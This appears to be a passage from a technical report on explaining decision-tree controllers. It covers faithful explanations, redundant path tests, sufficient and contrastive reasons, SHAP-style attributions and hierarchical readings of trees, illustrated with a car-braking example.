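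An accurate account of what caused a machine's behaviour can still mislead people if it suggests an intention or a way of working that the machine doesn't have. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this problem using research on human explanation. When people explain behaviour, they give a chain of causes and also attribute intentions, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty", and they do the same with machines.

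Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a text classifier in which one component selects words and another receives only those words and makes the decision. The selected words are faithful to what the second component received. However, the first component could have encoded its own decision in the positions of the words, so the final decision may not have come from their meaning, even though a reader would naturally assume it did. For one such classifier of film reviews, they could predict the decision from the positions alone 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier's design allowed it to use the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

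Names in a tree can mislead in a similar way. If an engineer renames Tree A's first test "dangerous gap", the displayed tree appears to assess danger, but the program computes exactly what it did before.

### Language models that put paths into words

Researchers have for some time used programs to describe tree controllers in words. Tambwekar and colleagues used templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for the tests and actions. More recent systems use large language models, which write more naturally but can add things that are not in the tree.

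In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain an agent's behaviour by training a tree to copy its actions, extracting the path for the current state, and giving that path to a language model with a description of the task. They tested the method on simulated search and rescue, in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. They had written the agents' behaviour themselves, so they knew the right explanations. Some agents explored all the rooms before dealing with any rubble or victims, while others dealt with these as they found them.

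In some states both kinds of agent would take the same next step. Without the path, GPT-4 described an exploring agent as trying to rescue someone, and it identified the strategy correctly in none of the 20 explanations that an expert checked. With the path, it identified the strategy correctly in 90% of them, but the agent's specific goal in only 35%. When an exploring agent was heading for a more distant target, it identified the goal correctly in 25%. Newer models may do better, since the study used GPT-4 and other models of that period.

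Zhang and colleagues' method relies partly on a doubtful inference, that if a path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the agent is choosing to ignore visible rubble. A feature may be missing from a path only because of the order of the tests. In the braking example, Tree A's path at (8, 6) doesn't test the closing speed, so a language model might write that the car is ignoring the closing speed, while from Tree B's path it might write that the car is ignoring the gap. Yet both cars follow the same rule, which depends on both features.

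Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the language model's explanation as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a template version of the path, which stayed closest to the tree. But participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some preferred an explanation they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been right for a different agent.

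Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not describe how the agent actually decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people predict each other's behaviour with rough ideas of what others are thinking. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, but not by how much an explanation improves users' predictions. A rough account may be enough for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next, but an engineer looking for a fault in the tree needs the exact tests.

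Qian and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe their Atari controllers in words. The tree's features are unnamed, so if a description of the Ms. Pac-Man controller mentions a ghost, that word cannot have come from the features alone. Before calling the description faithful, someone would have to show that one of the features tracks the ghost.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compares a language model with a method that builds explanations from the structure of a robot's controller. The controllers are behaviour trees, which organise a robot's tasks and are not the same as decision trees. The paper reports that the language model was less accurate on average and much slower. The model had to do the whole task from one large prompt, and the paper acknowledges that a system of several specialised steps might do better.

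### Testing the wording

A claim about a decision tree is easier to test than a language model's explanation of its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such self-explanations, partly because the model can answer differently each time and because asking for an explanation can change the answer. An ordinary tree always follows the same path from the same state, and asking for an explanation doesn't change that path.

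A tree also provides a reference for checking explanations. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) trains language models to imitate random trees of depth seven. Because the researchers know every comparison the tree makes, a program can score the explanations without a person or another language model as judge. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a test that doesn't need a tree: it identifies which concepts in a question most affect a language model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions them.

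*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) combines several checks on explanations of predictions about learners. Every number in an explanation must come from the underlying calculation, and every feature it cites must appear with its observed value. Other checks test whether those features influenced the prediction and whether the recommended action is the right one.

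Suppose a language model describes Tree A's decision at (8, 6) as "the car braked because the gap of 8 metres was dangerously short". The sentence would pass a check of its numbers, features and action, because the gap was 8 metres, the tree did test it, and the car did brake. But that check wouldn't cover the word "dangerously". To test whether the gap was dangerous, an engineer would have to work out how the two cars would have moved if ours had held its speed.

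## Why a path can contain tests the decision did not need

In the state (15, 6), the gap is not under 10 metres, so Tree A goes on to test the closing speed and brakes because it is over 5. Retracing gives the path "the gap is not under 10, and the closing speed is over 5". But the gap made no difference, since a car closing at 6 metres per second would have braked at a gap of either 8 or 80 metres. A reader might think the long gap was part of the reason for braking, although a long gap is normally a reason not to brake.

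Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) studied such unnecessary tests in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. A test is redundant if the other tests on the path guarantee the same action. They group tests by feature when counting, so if a path tests the gap twice, both tests are kept or dropped together.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

As in the previous section, a set of features suffices if its current values fix the action, and a sufficient reason is a minimal set that suffices. Contrastive explanations have a matching formula. Let $F$ be the set of all features, $v$ the current state and $f$ the controller's rule. A set of features $Y$ can change the action if

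$$\exists x:\quad x_{F \setminus Y} = v_{F \setminus Y} \ \text{ and }\ f(x) \neq f(v).$$

This means that changing only the features in $Y$ of the current state can lead to a different action. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind.

A sufficient reason supports "even if" statements, and a contrastive explanation supports "if" statements, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes. At (15, 6), the car would have braked even if the gap had been 80 metres, and it would have held its speed if the closing speed had been 4. Some recent papers, such as *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), use "sufficient reason" for any set of features that suffices, even one with unnecessary features. Here the term means a sufficient set with no unnecessary features.

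| State | Action | Features on Tree A's path | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 6) | Brake | *d*, *c* | {*c*} | {*c*} |
| (15, 3) | Hold speed | *d*, *c* | {*d*, *c*} | {*d*} and {*c*} |
| (8, 6) | Brake | *d* | {*d*} and {*c*} | {*d*, *c*} |

At (15, 3), both tests are necessary. The car would brake if the gap were shorter or if the closing speed were higher, so neither value alone guarantees that it holds its speed. At (8, 6), the path is as short as it can be, but it omits one of the two features that would have to change for the decision to change. A path can therefore include more tests than are needed to guarantee a decision, or omit features that would have to change to alter it.

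The last two columns of the table determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped without missing one of the sets. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. At (15, 3), the contrastive explanations are {*d*} and {*c*}, so a sufficient reason must contain both features. At (8, 6), the only contrastive explanation is {*d*, *c*}, so either feature alone is a sufficient reason.

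A set $S$ suffices exactly when the features outside $S$ cannot change the action, because both statements are about the states that agree with $v$ on $S$. If $S$ shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, that whole explanation lies outside $S$, so the action can change and $S$ does not suffice. If $S$ shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, none of them lies wholly outside $S$, so the action cannot change and $S$ suffices. The sets that suffice are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument works in the other direction.

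A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. At (15, 6) the gap belongs to neither kind, so it is irrelevant to that decision under both definitions.

### Redundant tests that no tree can avoid

Reordering the splits can remove a redundant test in one state and still leave one in another. Tree B tests only the closing speed to reach its decision at (15, 6). At (8, 3), however, it tests whether the closing speed is over 5, which it is not, and then brakes because the gap is under 10, even though the gap alone would have been enough to decide.

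Izza and colleagues prove that for some rules no order works. Suppose a car has $m$ warning signals, each of which is on or off, and brakes if at least one is on:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \dots \lor x_m.$$

Their Proposition 10 states that any tree that decides every state correctly has a path with $m$ tests for a decision that a single feature determines. They assume only that the tree never tests a signal whose value earlier tests on the path already determine.

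To prove this, let the root test any of the $m$ signals. If the signal is on, the car has to brake, so that branch ends in a leaf. If it is off, the car still has to brake when any of the other $m - 1$ signals is on, so the tree has to test one of them. The same argument applies each time a signal is off, until the tree has tested all $m$. If only the last signal tested is on, the car brakes after $m$ tests, although that signal alone is enough to require braking.

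With ten signals, nine of the ten tests on this path are redundant. The argument holds for any order of the signals, and every such tree has $m$ splits, so neither a better training program nor a search for the smallest tree can remove the redundancy. Trees A and B are examples with two signals, "the gap is under 10" and "the closing speed is over 5". Changing the order of the splits only changes which braking states have the redundant test on their path.

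A similar argument applies to almost every tree of Tree A's size. Suppose a tree has two actions, three leaves and a different feature at each of its two splits. The two lower leaves must have different actions, or the lower split would be pointless, so one of them has the same action as the upper leaf. On the path to that lower leaf, the root's test is redundant.

A tree with more actions can avoid redundancy. If Tree A coasted instead of braking when the gap is at least 10 metres and the closing speed is over 5, every test on every path would be necessary. In general, a tree has no redundant paths only if removing any condition from a path would mean the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the action. Izza and colleagues argue that very few rules have a tree like this, and that training programs are extremely unlikely to produce one.

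### Finding the tests to drop

Redundant tests are easy to find in a finished tree. The procedure compares the current state's path with every path that leads to a different action. For each of those other paths, it lists the features on which the two paths conflict, meaning that no value of the feature satisfies both. It then goes through the features on the current path one at a time and drops a feature if every list still contains at least one feature that has not been dropped.

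A path can contain unnecessary tests because an explanation has to rule out every other action, and one contradicting feature is enough to rule out a path to another action. A feature can therefore be dropped if at least one of the remaining features still contradicts each of those paths.

In Tree A, the path for (15, 6) has one rival, the path for holding speed. Both paths require a gap of at least 10, so they conflict only on the closing speed, and the list is {*c*}. The gap can be dropped, but the closing speed must stay because nothing else rules out the rival, so the result is *c*. For (15, 3), the rivals are the two braking paths, with the lists {*d*} and {*c*}, so both features must stay.

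The method removes more from a published tree for tic-tac-toe positions. One of its paths tests five squares, requiring an X in the top right and bottom right, and no X in the centre, top left or bottom left. Three paths lead to the other result, and their lists are {bottom right}, {top right} and {top left, top right}. Every list contains at least one of the two squares with an X, so the other three tests are unnecessary. Izza and colleagues checked all eight combinations of those three squares, and the result was the same each time.

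*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes a version that a person could carry out by hand on a small tree. The person chooses which features to keep and crosses out the branches that their current values rule out. If all the remaining leaves have the same action, those features suffice. The person then repeats the check with one feature fewer.

Both versions run in polynomial time, so their running time grows moderately with the size of the tree. Izza and colleagues tested trees of depth six or less. Finding one sufficient reason took at most 0.003 seconds on average for any dataset, while training a tree took 70 seconds on average. Computing time is therefore no reason to show people the full path.

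The method does not always find the smallest sufficient reason, because the result can depend on the order in which it drops features. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees in which one decision has exactly two sufficient reasons, whose sizes can be chosen freely. If one has two features and the other has 20, some orders leave the method with the 20-feature reason, from which it cannot drop any single feature.

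Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every tree. One method lists the contrastive explanations, at most one per rival path, and uses a solver to find their smallest hitting set. The difficulty rarely matters in practice for the trees in this report, because a path with six features has only 64 subsets and a computer can try them all.

### How common redundant tests are

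Izza and colleagues used Interpretable AI, a program intended to produce trees that people can understand, to train trees with a maximum depth of six on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in a tree had at least one redundant feature. The table gives some of their results, and its last column covers only the redundant paths.

| Dataset | Nodes | Paths | Redundant paths | Average share of redundant features |
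|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 43 | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| mushroom | 39 | 20 | 80% | 24% |
| divorce | 15 | 8 | 50% | 24% |
| adult | 83 | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| bank | 113 | 57 | 5% | 18% |
| pendigits | 121 | 61 | 0% | none |
| splice | 7 | 4 | 0% | none |

A tree's size is a poor guide to its redundancy. Half of the paths in the 15-node "divorce" tree were redundant, compared with only 5% in the 113-node "bank" tree. The number of classes may partly explain redundancy. The "pendigits" tree sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, so fewer of its paths share a result than in a two-class tree. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the "bank" tree has only two classes.

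The researchers also tested trees from "optimal sparse" programs, which search for the best balance of accuracy and size. In the published examples, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. These examples included the two trees that Rudin and colleagues compared for the Monk 2 problem. The standard program's tree had 16 leaves and 62% redundant paths, while the optimal tree had nine leaves and 55% redundant paths. The optimal program removed almost half of the leaves but only slightly reduced the share of redundant paths. Its formula penalizes each leaf, so a redundant test adds no penalty if the tree needs that split for other states.

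Izza and colleagues found redundant paths in all 24 trees they list from textbooks and other well-known publications. Eight of these trees have five nodes, like Tree A, and in each, one of the three paths is redundant, as expected from the argument about three leaves.

Much deeper trees had paths much longer than their decisions required. On a thyroid disease dataset, another program produced a tree of depth 48. One of its paths had length 40, while the sufficient reasons for the same decision had five or six features. Part of this difference probably arises because that program's trees often test the same feature repeatedly.

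All of these trees are classifiers, so the figures may not hold for controllers. Izza and colleagues also estimated that, on average, 20.1% of inputs reach a redundant path, rising to 89% for the "car" tree. But they gave every possible combination of feature values equal weight, and a controller visits some states far more often than others.

Tree A and Tree B have the same share of redundant paths, but on the drive with 100 recorded states, a passenger would see a redundant test more often with Tree A. The gap was under 10 metres in 10 states, and the closing speed was over 5 in 20. Tree A's redundant path is for a long gap and a high closing speed, so between 10 and 20 states reach it, depending on how many have both a short gap and a high closing speed. Tree B's redundant path is for a low closing speed and a short gap, so at most 10 states reach it.

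### Whether a redundant test makes an explanation worse

A path with a redundant test is still a true account of the steps the tree computed. The redundancy becomes a problem when people treat the path as a list of the things that mattered. In a medical example, Izza and colleagues suggest that unnecessary conditions in an explanation could distract a doctor from the symptoms crucial to the diagnosis. This is plausible, but they did not test it with doctors or anyone else.

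They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. This seems too strong for small trees. On a path with four features, a redundancy of 25% means one unnecessary feature, and most people can cope with that. The conclusion is more convincing for the thyroid tree, where a person would have to read 40 tests to find the five or six features that determine the result.

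*ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that keeps the path's conditions instead of reducing them to a sufficient reason. It only merges conditions on the same feature, so that "over 0" and "over 5" become "over 5". One argument for this choice is that users often know only some of the measurements. Someone who knows that the gap is 15 metres but not the closing speed can't tell whether Tree A will brake or hold speed, so there is no single action to explain and the definition of a sufficient reason does not apply. The tool also lets users add conditions to an explanation, and a minimal explanation may no longer be minimal once they do.

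Merging tests and dropping features remove different things, and an explanation can still be narrower than necessary after both. Izza and colleagues discuss a tree that predicts reoffending. For one person, the test for juvenile crimes is redundant because the number of previous offences and the age are enough to determine the prediction. The path gives a narrow range for the number of offences because the tree tests that number twice, but any number from two upwards would lead to the same prediction for people aged 25 or under. Izza and colleagues' method keeps or drops whole features, so it does not widen this range.

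The reason can be stated as an exact value or as a range. By the definition with exact values, the reason for braking at (15, 6) is that the closing speed is 6. Izza and colleagues prefer the condition from the path, which is "the closing speed is over 5". This is more useful because it holds for every state that reaches the same leaf, and the driver can see from it where the limit is.

### Several reasons for one decision

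One decision can have many sufficient reasons. In a tree for a dataset called coil2000, Izza and colleagues found a ten-test path with 39 sufficient reasons, each containing two to four features. All 39 are correct, so whoever designs the display has to choose which one to show, and a company could choose the one that makes its system look most sensible.

A feature is therefore redundant only relative to a particular sufficient reason, and it may appear in another. To find the features that appear in every sufficient reason for a path, Izza and colleagues suggest listing all the reasons, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. By the duality, a feature appears in every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can change the action. This is much easier to check, because an engineer can test one feature at a time. At (15, 6) the closing speed passes this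 check, but at (8, 6) neither feature does, because the car would still brake if only one of them changed.

Another solution is to consider only the features on the path. At (8, 6), the only sufficient reason is then the gap for Tree A and the closing speed for Tree B. This narrows the choice, but the explanation again depends on which of two equivalent trees the car uses. An explanation of the rule has to allow for both reasons.

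### States that cannot occur

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a car with Tree A works only in a depot where no vehicle reverses or goes faster than 5 metres per second, so the closing speed is never over 5. At (15, 3), the gap alone determines the action in every state the car can encounter. Under the standard definition, a sufficient reason must still include the closing speed, because the car would brake in states such as (15, 6), which are impossible in the depot.

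The resulting explanation is longer than necessary but not false, because a set of features that determines the action in all states also determines it in the possible ones. The reverse does not hold, so an explanation that relies on the depot's speed limit may fail outside the depot.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such connections between features can also greatly increase the number of explanations, many of them superfluous. They propose three new types of explanation that take the constraints into account. They decide which explanations to discard by comparing coverage, the set of cases each one explains. Their explanations can be based on all possible cases or only a sample, such as a dataset.

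For trees, Izza and colleagues' method lets an engineer write constraints as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, that one holds too" and still find a sufficient reason in polynomial time. The rules can exclude impossible combinations of measurements, such as a closing speed over 5 in the depot.

It is harder to say which states are possible for a controller, because they depend partly on what the controller does. For example, a car that brakes early will rarely come within 2 metres of another car. To find the states the car can reach, an engineer needs a model of how both cars move. If the model is wrong, an explanation limited to those states may leave out a test that matters. An explanation that covers all states is valid for the tree whatever happens on the road, so it is the better choice for a safety engineer. A depot worker may be better served by the shorter explanation, which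 covers only the reachable states.

Researchers have also relaxed the guarantee by asking for a set of features that fixes the result with high probability. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* notes that such sets can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose that at a gap of 15 metres the closing speed is over 5 only 2% of the time. The gap then fixes the action with 98% probability, and the explanation omits the closing speed. But the car has to brake in those 2% of cases, so the shorter explanation would hide the most important part of the rule.

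### Controllers that set a number or act repeatedly

Many controllers choose a number, such as how hard to brake. Two states then hardly ever lead to exactly the same output, and almost every feature would be necessary. Marques-Silva solves this with a tolerance δ. The features in $S$ suffice if every state with the same values for them gives an output within δ of the current one:

$$\forall x:\quad x_S = v_S \ \Rightarrow\ |f(x) - f(v)| \le \delta.$$

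Take the earlier tree that brakes at 2 + 0.5*c* metres per second squared if the gap is under 10 metres and at 0.3*c* otherwise. With a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed *c* of 6, it brakes at 1.8. If the closing speed is always between 0 and 10, the output at this gap is between 0 and 3, never more than 1.8 from the current value. The gap alone is therefore a sufficient reason at a tolerance of 2, but at a tolerance of 1 the closing speed is necessary too. The larger tolerance gives a shorter explanation because it counts both no braking and braking at 3 as similar to 1.8, which few drivers would accept.

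The definitions so far apply to one state at a time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* also defines a global sufficient reason, a set of features that determines the result in every state. For the three-split tree that controls the ten-room building, the temperatures of two rooms are a global sufficient reason, because the tree uses only those. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues that explanations of whole controllers often come from a limited set of runs or features, with no formal way to check how closely they match the real decision process. A tree's global sufficient reason does not have this weakness, but it only names the features and doesn't describe how the controller uses them.

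Explaining a whole run is harder, because each action affects the states that follow. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) made what it calls a first attempt to define abductive explanations for decisions over several steps. It studies neural network controllers, but the same issue arises with trees.

In the run from the first section, the car brakes at (15, 6), holds its speed at (10.5, 3) and brakes again at (7.5, 3). Explaining each decision separately takes four measurements: the closing speed for the first, both features for the second and the gap for the third. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the first gap and closing speed determine every later state, so those two measurements are enough to explain all three actions. If the car ahead may brake at any moment, the first state no longer determines the later ones, and the explanation also needs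 measurements from later steps.

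## How the nodes of a tree are read as a hierarchy

A path explains one decision, but someone who has to approve or repair a controller needs to understand the whole tree. People usually read a tree from the top down, treating the upper nodes as broad situations and the lower nodes as refinements of them. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, consider this hierarchical reading a strength of trees, because a reader can work out how the whole tree behaves from the effects of its parts.

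### Building a hierarchical reading

A person can build one in six steps:

1. Write each node's region as the results of all the tests above it, joined by "and".
2. Count how often recorded runs reach the node.
3. Record the actions that the controller took there.
4. Give the region a name.
5. Merge neighbouring branches that act alike.
6. State the most common action as the default and add the exceptions, starting at the root.

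Suppose a car with Tree A records 1,000 steps. A gap under 10 metres counts as "near" and any other gap as "far", while a closing speed over 5 metres per second counts as "fast" and any other as "slow". In this invented log, the car was far and slow in 820 steps, far and fast in 60, near and slow in 100, and near and fast in 20. The first four steps of the procedure give this table:

| Region | Steps | Share with braking | Name |
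|---|---|---|---|
| Every state (the root) | 1,000 | 18% | Driving |
| *d* under 10 | 120 | 100% | Near |
| *d* at least 10 | 880 | 7% | Far |
| *d* at least 10 and *c* over 5 | 60 | 100% | Far and fast |
| *d* at least 10 and *c* at most 5 | 820 | 0% | Far and slow |

The two leaves below the lower split have different actions, so there is nothing to merge. If Tree A also tested the closing speed of near cars and braked either way, the two leaves under that test would become one. The finished reading is that the car normally holds its speed. If it is near the car ahead, it brakes, and if it is far away, it holds its speed unless it is closing fast.

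The same steps give a different reading of Tree B, in which the car brakes when it is closing fast and otherwise holds its speed unless it is near. Closing speed is the main distinction in this reading, whereas in the reading of Tree A it is a detail of driving far behind another car. Each reading follows the order of tests in its own tree, but the trees are equivalent, so a reader who concludes from Tree A that the gap matters more than closing speed is wrong about the rule. Merging all the braking leaves, wherever they are in the tree, gives "brake if near or fast" for both trees, which describes the rule correctly but is no longer a hierarchy.

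The word "normally" comes from the log, not from the tree. In a traffic jam, where most gaps are short, the same tree would give a reading in which the car brakes by default. The log can also contain situations that the reading leaves out. In 20 steps, probably the most dangerous of the drive, the car was near and fast, but Tree A has no node for them. A low visit count is also a poor reason to ignore a branch, although some programs prune trees by visit count.

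Errors enter most easily when nodes are named. "Far" is accurate for its node because it is only short for "the gap is at least 10 metres". An engineer might prefer "safe distance", but that is a claim about what would happen next, and it can be false for states that reach the node. For example, with a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, so it would hit that car.

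### Crediting each test with its effect

A reader may also want to know how much each test contributed to a decision. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe a method by a programmer named Saabas that follows the path and records how the average output changes at each split. For the braking example, the output is the share of recorded steps with braking, so

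$$\text{credit of a test} = \text{share of braking after it} - \text{share of braking before it}.$$

Take a far and fast state. In Tree A, the share of braking is 0.18 at the root, falls to 60/880 = 0.07 once the gap turns out to be long, and rises to 1 at the leaf. The gap therefore gets −0.11 and the closing speed +0.93. In Tree B, the closing speed takes the share from 0.18 straight to 1, so it gets +0.82 and the gap gets 0. The credits always add up to the same total for the same state, here 0.82, but the trees divide it differently:

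| State | Tree A: gap | Tree A: closing speed | Tree B: gap | Tree B: closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far and fast | −0.11 | +0.93 | 0 | +0.82 |
| Near and slow | +0.82 | 0 | +0.89 | −0.07 |
| Near and fast | +0.82 | 0 | 0 | +0.82 |

Tree A's path for a far and fast state contains a redundant test of the gap. These credits improve on the bare path in one respect, since the minus sign shows that the long gap counted against braking. For a near and fast state, however, the credits are no better than the path, because whichever feature the tree tests first receives all the credit.

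Lundberg and colleagues show that the method can give a feature less credit when the feature matters more. In their example, a tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. For a patient with both, the tree tests fever first, which raises the average to 40, and then cough, which raises it to 80. Fever therefore gets 20 points and cough gets 40, although both affect the score equally. The researchers then add 10 points for everyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the new tree tests it first, and its credit falls from 40 to 25.

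Crediting each test with the change it makes in the tree's average output favours tests near the leaves, and longer paths make this bias worse. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows the bias for rules that require several conditions at once, where every condition deserves equal credit. With three independent conditions, each true half of the time, the average output along the path where all three hold rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The last test therefore gets four times as much credit as the first. A person who reads the tree from the top might make the opposite mistake and give the root the most weight.

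### Averaging over the orders

SHAP values, which Lundberg and colleagues recommend instead, take the order out of the calculation by averaging over all possible orders of the features. Let $v(S)$ be the expected share of braking when only the features in $S$ are known. With two features, the credit of the gap is

$$\phi_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(d) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(d,c) - v(c)\big].$$

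For a near and fast state, $v(\varnothing)$ is 0.18 and the other three values are 1, because either feature alone is enough to require braking. The gap and the closing speed each get 0.41, whichever tree the car uses. In the medical example, fever and cough each get 30 points.

The researchers also asked 34 people on a crowdsourcing site to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. Fewer participants attributed more of the rise to fever, which the tree tested first, and fewer still attributed more to cough, as the Saabas method does. The result supports giving equal credit to two conditions when both are necessary, but it comes from one very small tree, and the participants were not experts in machine learning.

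Calculating $v$ exactly can take a long time, so TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm, estimates it from the number of training cases at each node. This makes the result depend on the structure of the tree again. For a far and fast state, the algorithm needs the expected share of braking when only the long gap is known. Tree A tests the gap first, so the algorithm gets the correct value, 60/880 or 0.068. In Tree B it first reaches the test of closing speed, which is unknown, so it follows both branches and weights them by all the steps in the log, 8% of which were fast. This gives 0.08. The credit of the gap is then −0.056 in Tree A and −0.050 in Tree B.

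*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) identifies the cause as a hidden assumption that the features in the splits are independent of the others. They are not independent in the log, where 17% of near steps were fast but only 7% of far steps were.

The error in the braking example is too small to matter, but it can be much larger. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two equivalent trees for which TreeSHAP ranks the same two features in opposite orders, for every input in one region. In another pair, from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature gets positive credit in one tree and negative credit in the other. These pairs prove that such reversals are possible but not that they are common. An engineer can rule them out by calculating $v$ from the controller's actions and the log, without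 using the counts in the tree.

### Why a test is at the top

A standard tree-building program chooses the root by how well each test sorts the recorded actions, so the root may not be the most important test. The program compares tests by impurity, a measure of how mixed the actions still are after the split. One common version is the chance that two steps drawn at random from the same node have different actions. If the action is braking in a share $p$ of the node's steps and not braking in the rest, this chance is $2p(1-p)$.

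At the root, before any split, the impurity of the braking log is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.30. Testing the gap lowers the average impurity to 0.11, because all near steps have the same action and only the far steps are mixed. Testing the closing speed lowers it only to 0.18. The program therefore tests the gap first and builds Tree A.

The program splits on the gap first because the log has 100 near and slow steps and only 60 far and fast ones. If the counts were reversed, as they might be on a motorway, the same program would build Tree B. The calculation includes no measure of danger, of how serious a mistake would be or of what a driver cares about.

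The choice of impurity measure also changes the tree. Ashok and colleagues (2021) used six measures to build ordinary trees for the same cruise-control table, and all the trees reproduced the table exactly. The smallest was the 987-node tree from the first section. Two other common measures gave trees with 1,043 and 1,065 nodes, and a measure that counts only the mistakes in the worse half of a split gave one with 89,503. Each of these trees, read as a hierarchy, would describe the same controller with a different set of broad situations.

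Trees can also change when the data change slightly. Suppose a program builds a tree from 100 steps drawn at random from the braking log and chooses only between the two tests. The sample should contain about ten near and slow steps and six far and fast ones, but in roughly one sample in eight, the far and fast steps will outnumber the near and slow ones, and the program will build Tree B. The car would behave the same, but an engineer who compared the two trees might think the controller had learned a new strategy.

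*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measures this effect on data about sarcoma, a type of tumour. The researchers trained one tree on half of the data and another on all of it, then measured the distance between the two structures. The distance was 11.21% of the maximum possible for two trees of depth four with a standard method, and 0.18% with a method designed to keep the structure stable. This is a single comparison, and stability only makes a reading repeatable. A program that always puts the gap first would produce the same hierarchy every time without making the gap more important.

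### Tests that an expert chooses

Some methods let an engineer shape the hierarchy instead of deriving it from the log alone. In the program by Ashok and colleagues, the engineer can enter a template for a test, such as the gap plus some multiple of the difference in speed, and the program searches for suitable numbers. The engineer can also see how well each candidate test separates the actions at each node, and pick one that is easy to explain even if another separates them better. The program can finish the tree by itself at any point.

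An engineer can influence the order more quickly by assigning a priority between 0 and 1 to each method that proposes tests. The program divides the impurity of each test by its method's priority and chooses the test with the lowest result. Suppose tests of the closing speed have priority 1 and tests of the gap have priority ½. On the braking log, the gap now scores 0.11/½ = 0.22 and the closing speed still scores 0.18, so the program builds Tree B. This tree matches how an engineer who thinks of driving mainly in terms of speed sees the task, and the car behaves as before.

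The same program groups categories, which matters for naming. If red, blue and green are stored as 0, 1 and 2, an ordinary test can separate red from the other two but can't group red and green without blue. The program can make that group with a single split. It also has a setting that allows slightly worse sorting in return for larger groups. Whether "red or green" deserves a name, such as "warning colours", depends on what the colours mean in the system.

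Names based on expert tests are more informative, but they can be false in more ways. For example, "accelerating is safe" is a natural name for the region that passes the root test of the 11-node cruise-control tree. The test assumes that no car brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. If the car ahead can brake harder than that, the name is false for some states on a real road, even though the tree still matches the computed controller in every state. An engineer can check the name "far" just by reading the threshold, but has to test the model of the cars to check "accelerating is safe".

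### Regions that share more than an action

Tree A's near leaf contains both (8, 6), where the car is closing fast, and (8, −4), where the car ahead is pulling away. The controller brakes in both states, so a tree that sorts states by action does not need to separate them, but a person trying to understand the situation would probably want to.

Bewley and Lawry developed TripleTree for this purpose. It describes a controller from the outside, using only recorded states, actions and rewards, and looks for regions where three things are similar. They are the action, the value (the discounted reward that the controller goes on to collect) and the change in the state by the next step. The program scores a possible split by

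$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D},$$

where each $Q$ is the reduction in variation that the split achieves, each $I$ is the variation before any split, and the letters stand for action, value and change. The weights θ are up to the user. With all the weight on the action, the result is an ordinary copy of the controller. With more weight on the change in the state, the program would tend to separate (8, 6) from (8, −4), because the gap shrinks in one and grows in the other.

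Bewley and Lawry first tested this on a simulated vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end, where the state consists of position and speed. No single hierarchy was best for predicting actions, changes and value. Trees that weighted all three equally predicted actions and changes almost as well as trees built to predict only one of them, though they needed more leaves to do so. They predicted value noticeably worse, because it often varied within regions where the action stayed the same.

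Each leaf also stores how often the vehicle moved from it to each other leaf. In the run from the first section, the car moves from "far and fast" to "far and slow" and then to "near". The program counts an unbroken stay in a leaf once, however many steps it lasts. Bewley and Lawry also explain why an action changed between two steps and suggest joining such explanations with "then". For the same run, this would give "the car held its speed because it was no longer closing fast, then braked because it was near". This is closer to what a passenger would ask about than three separate paths are.

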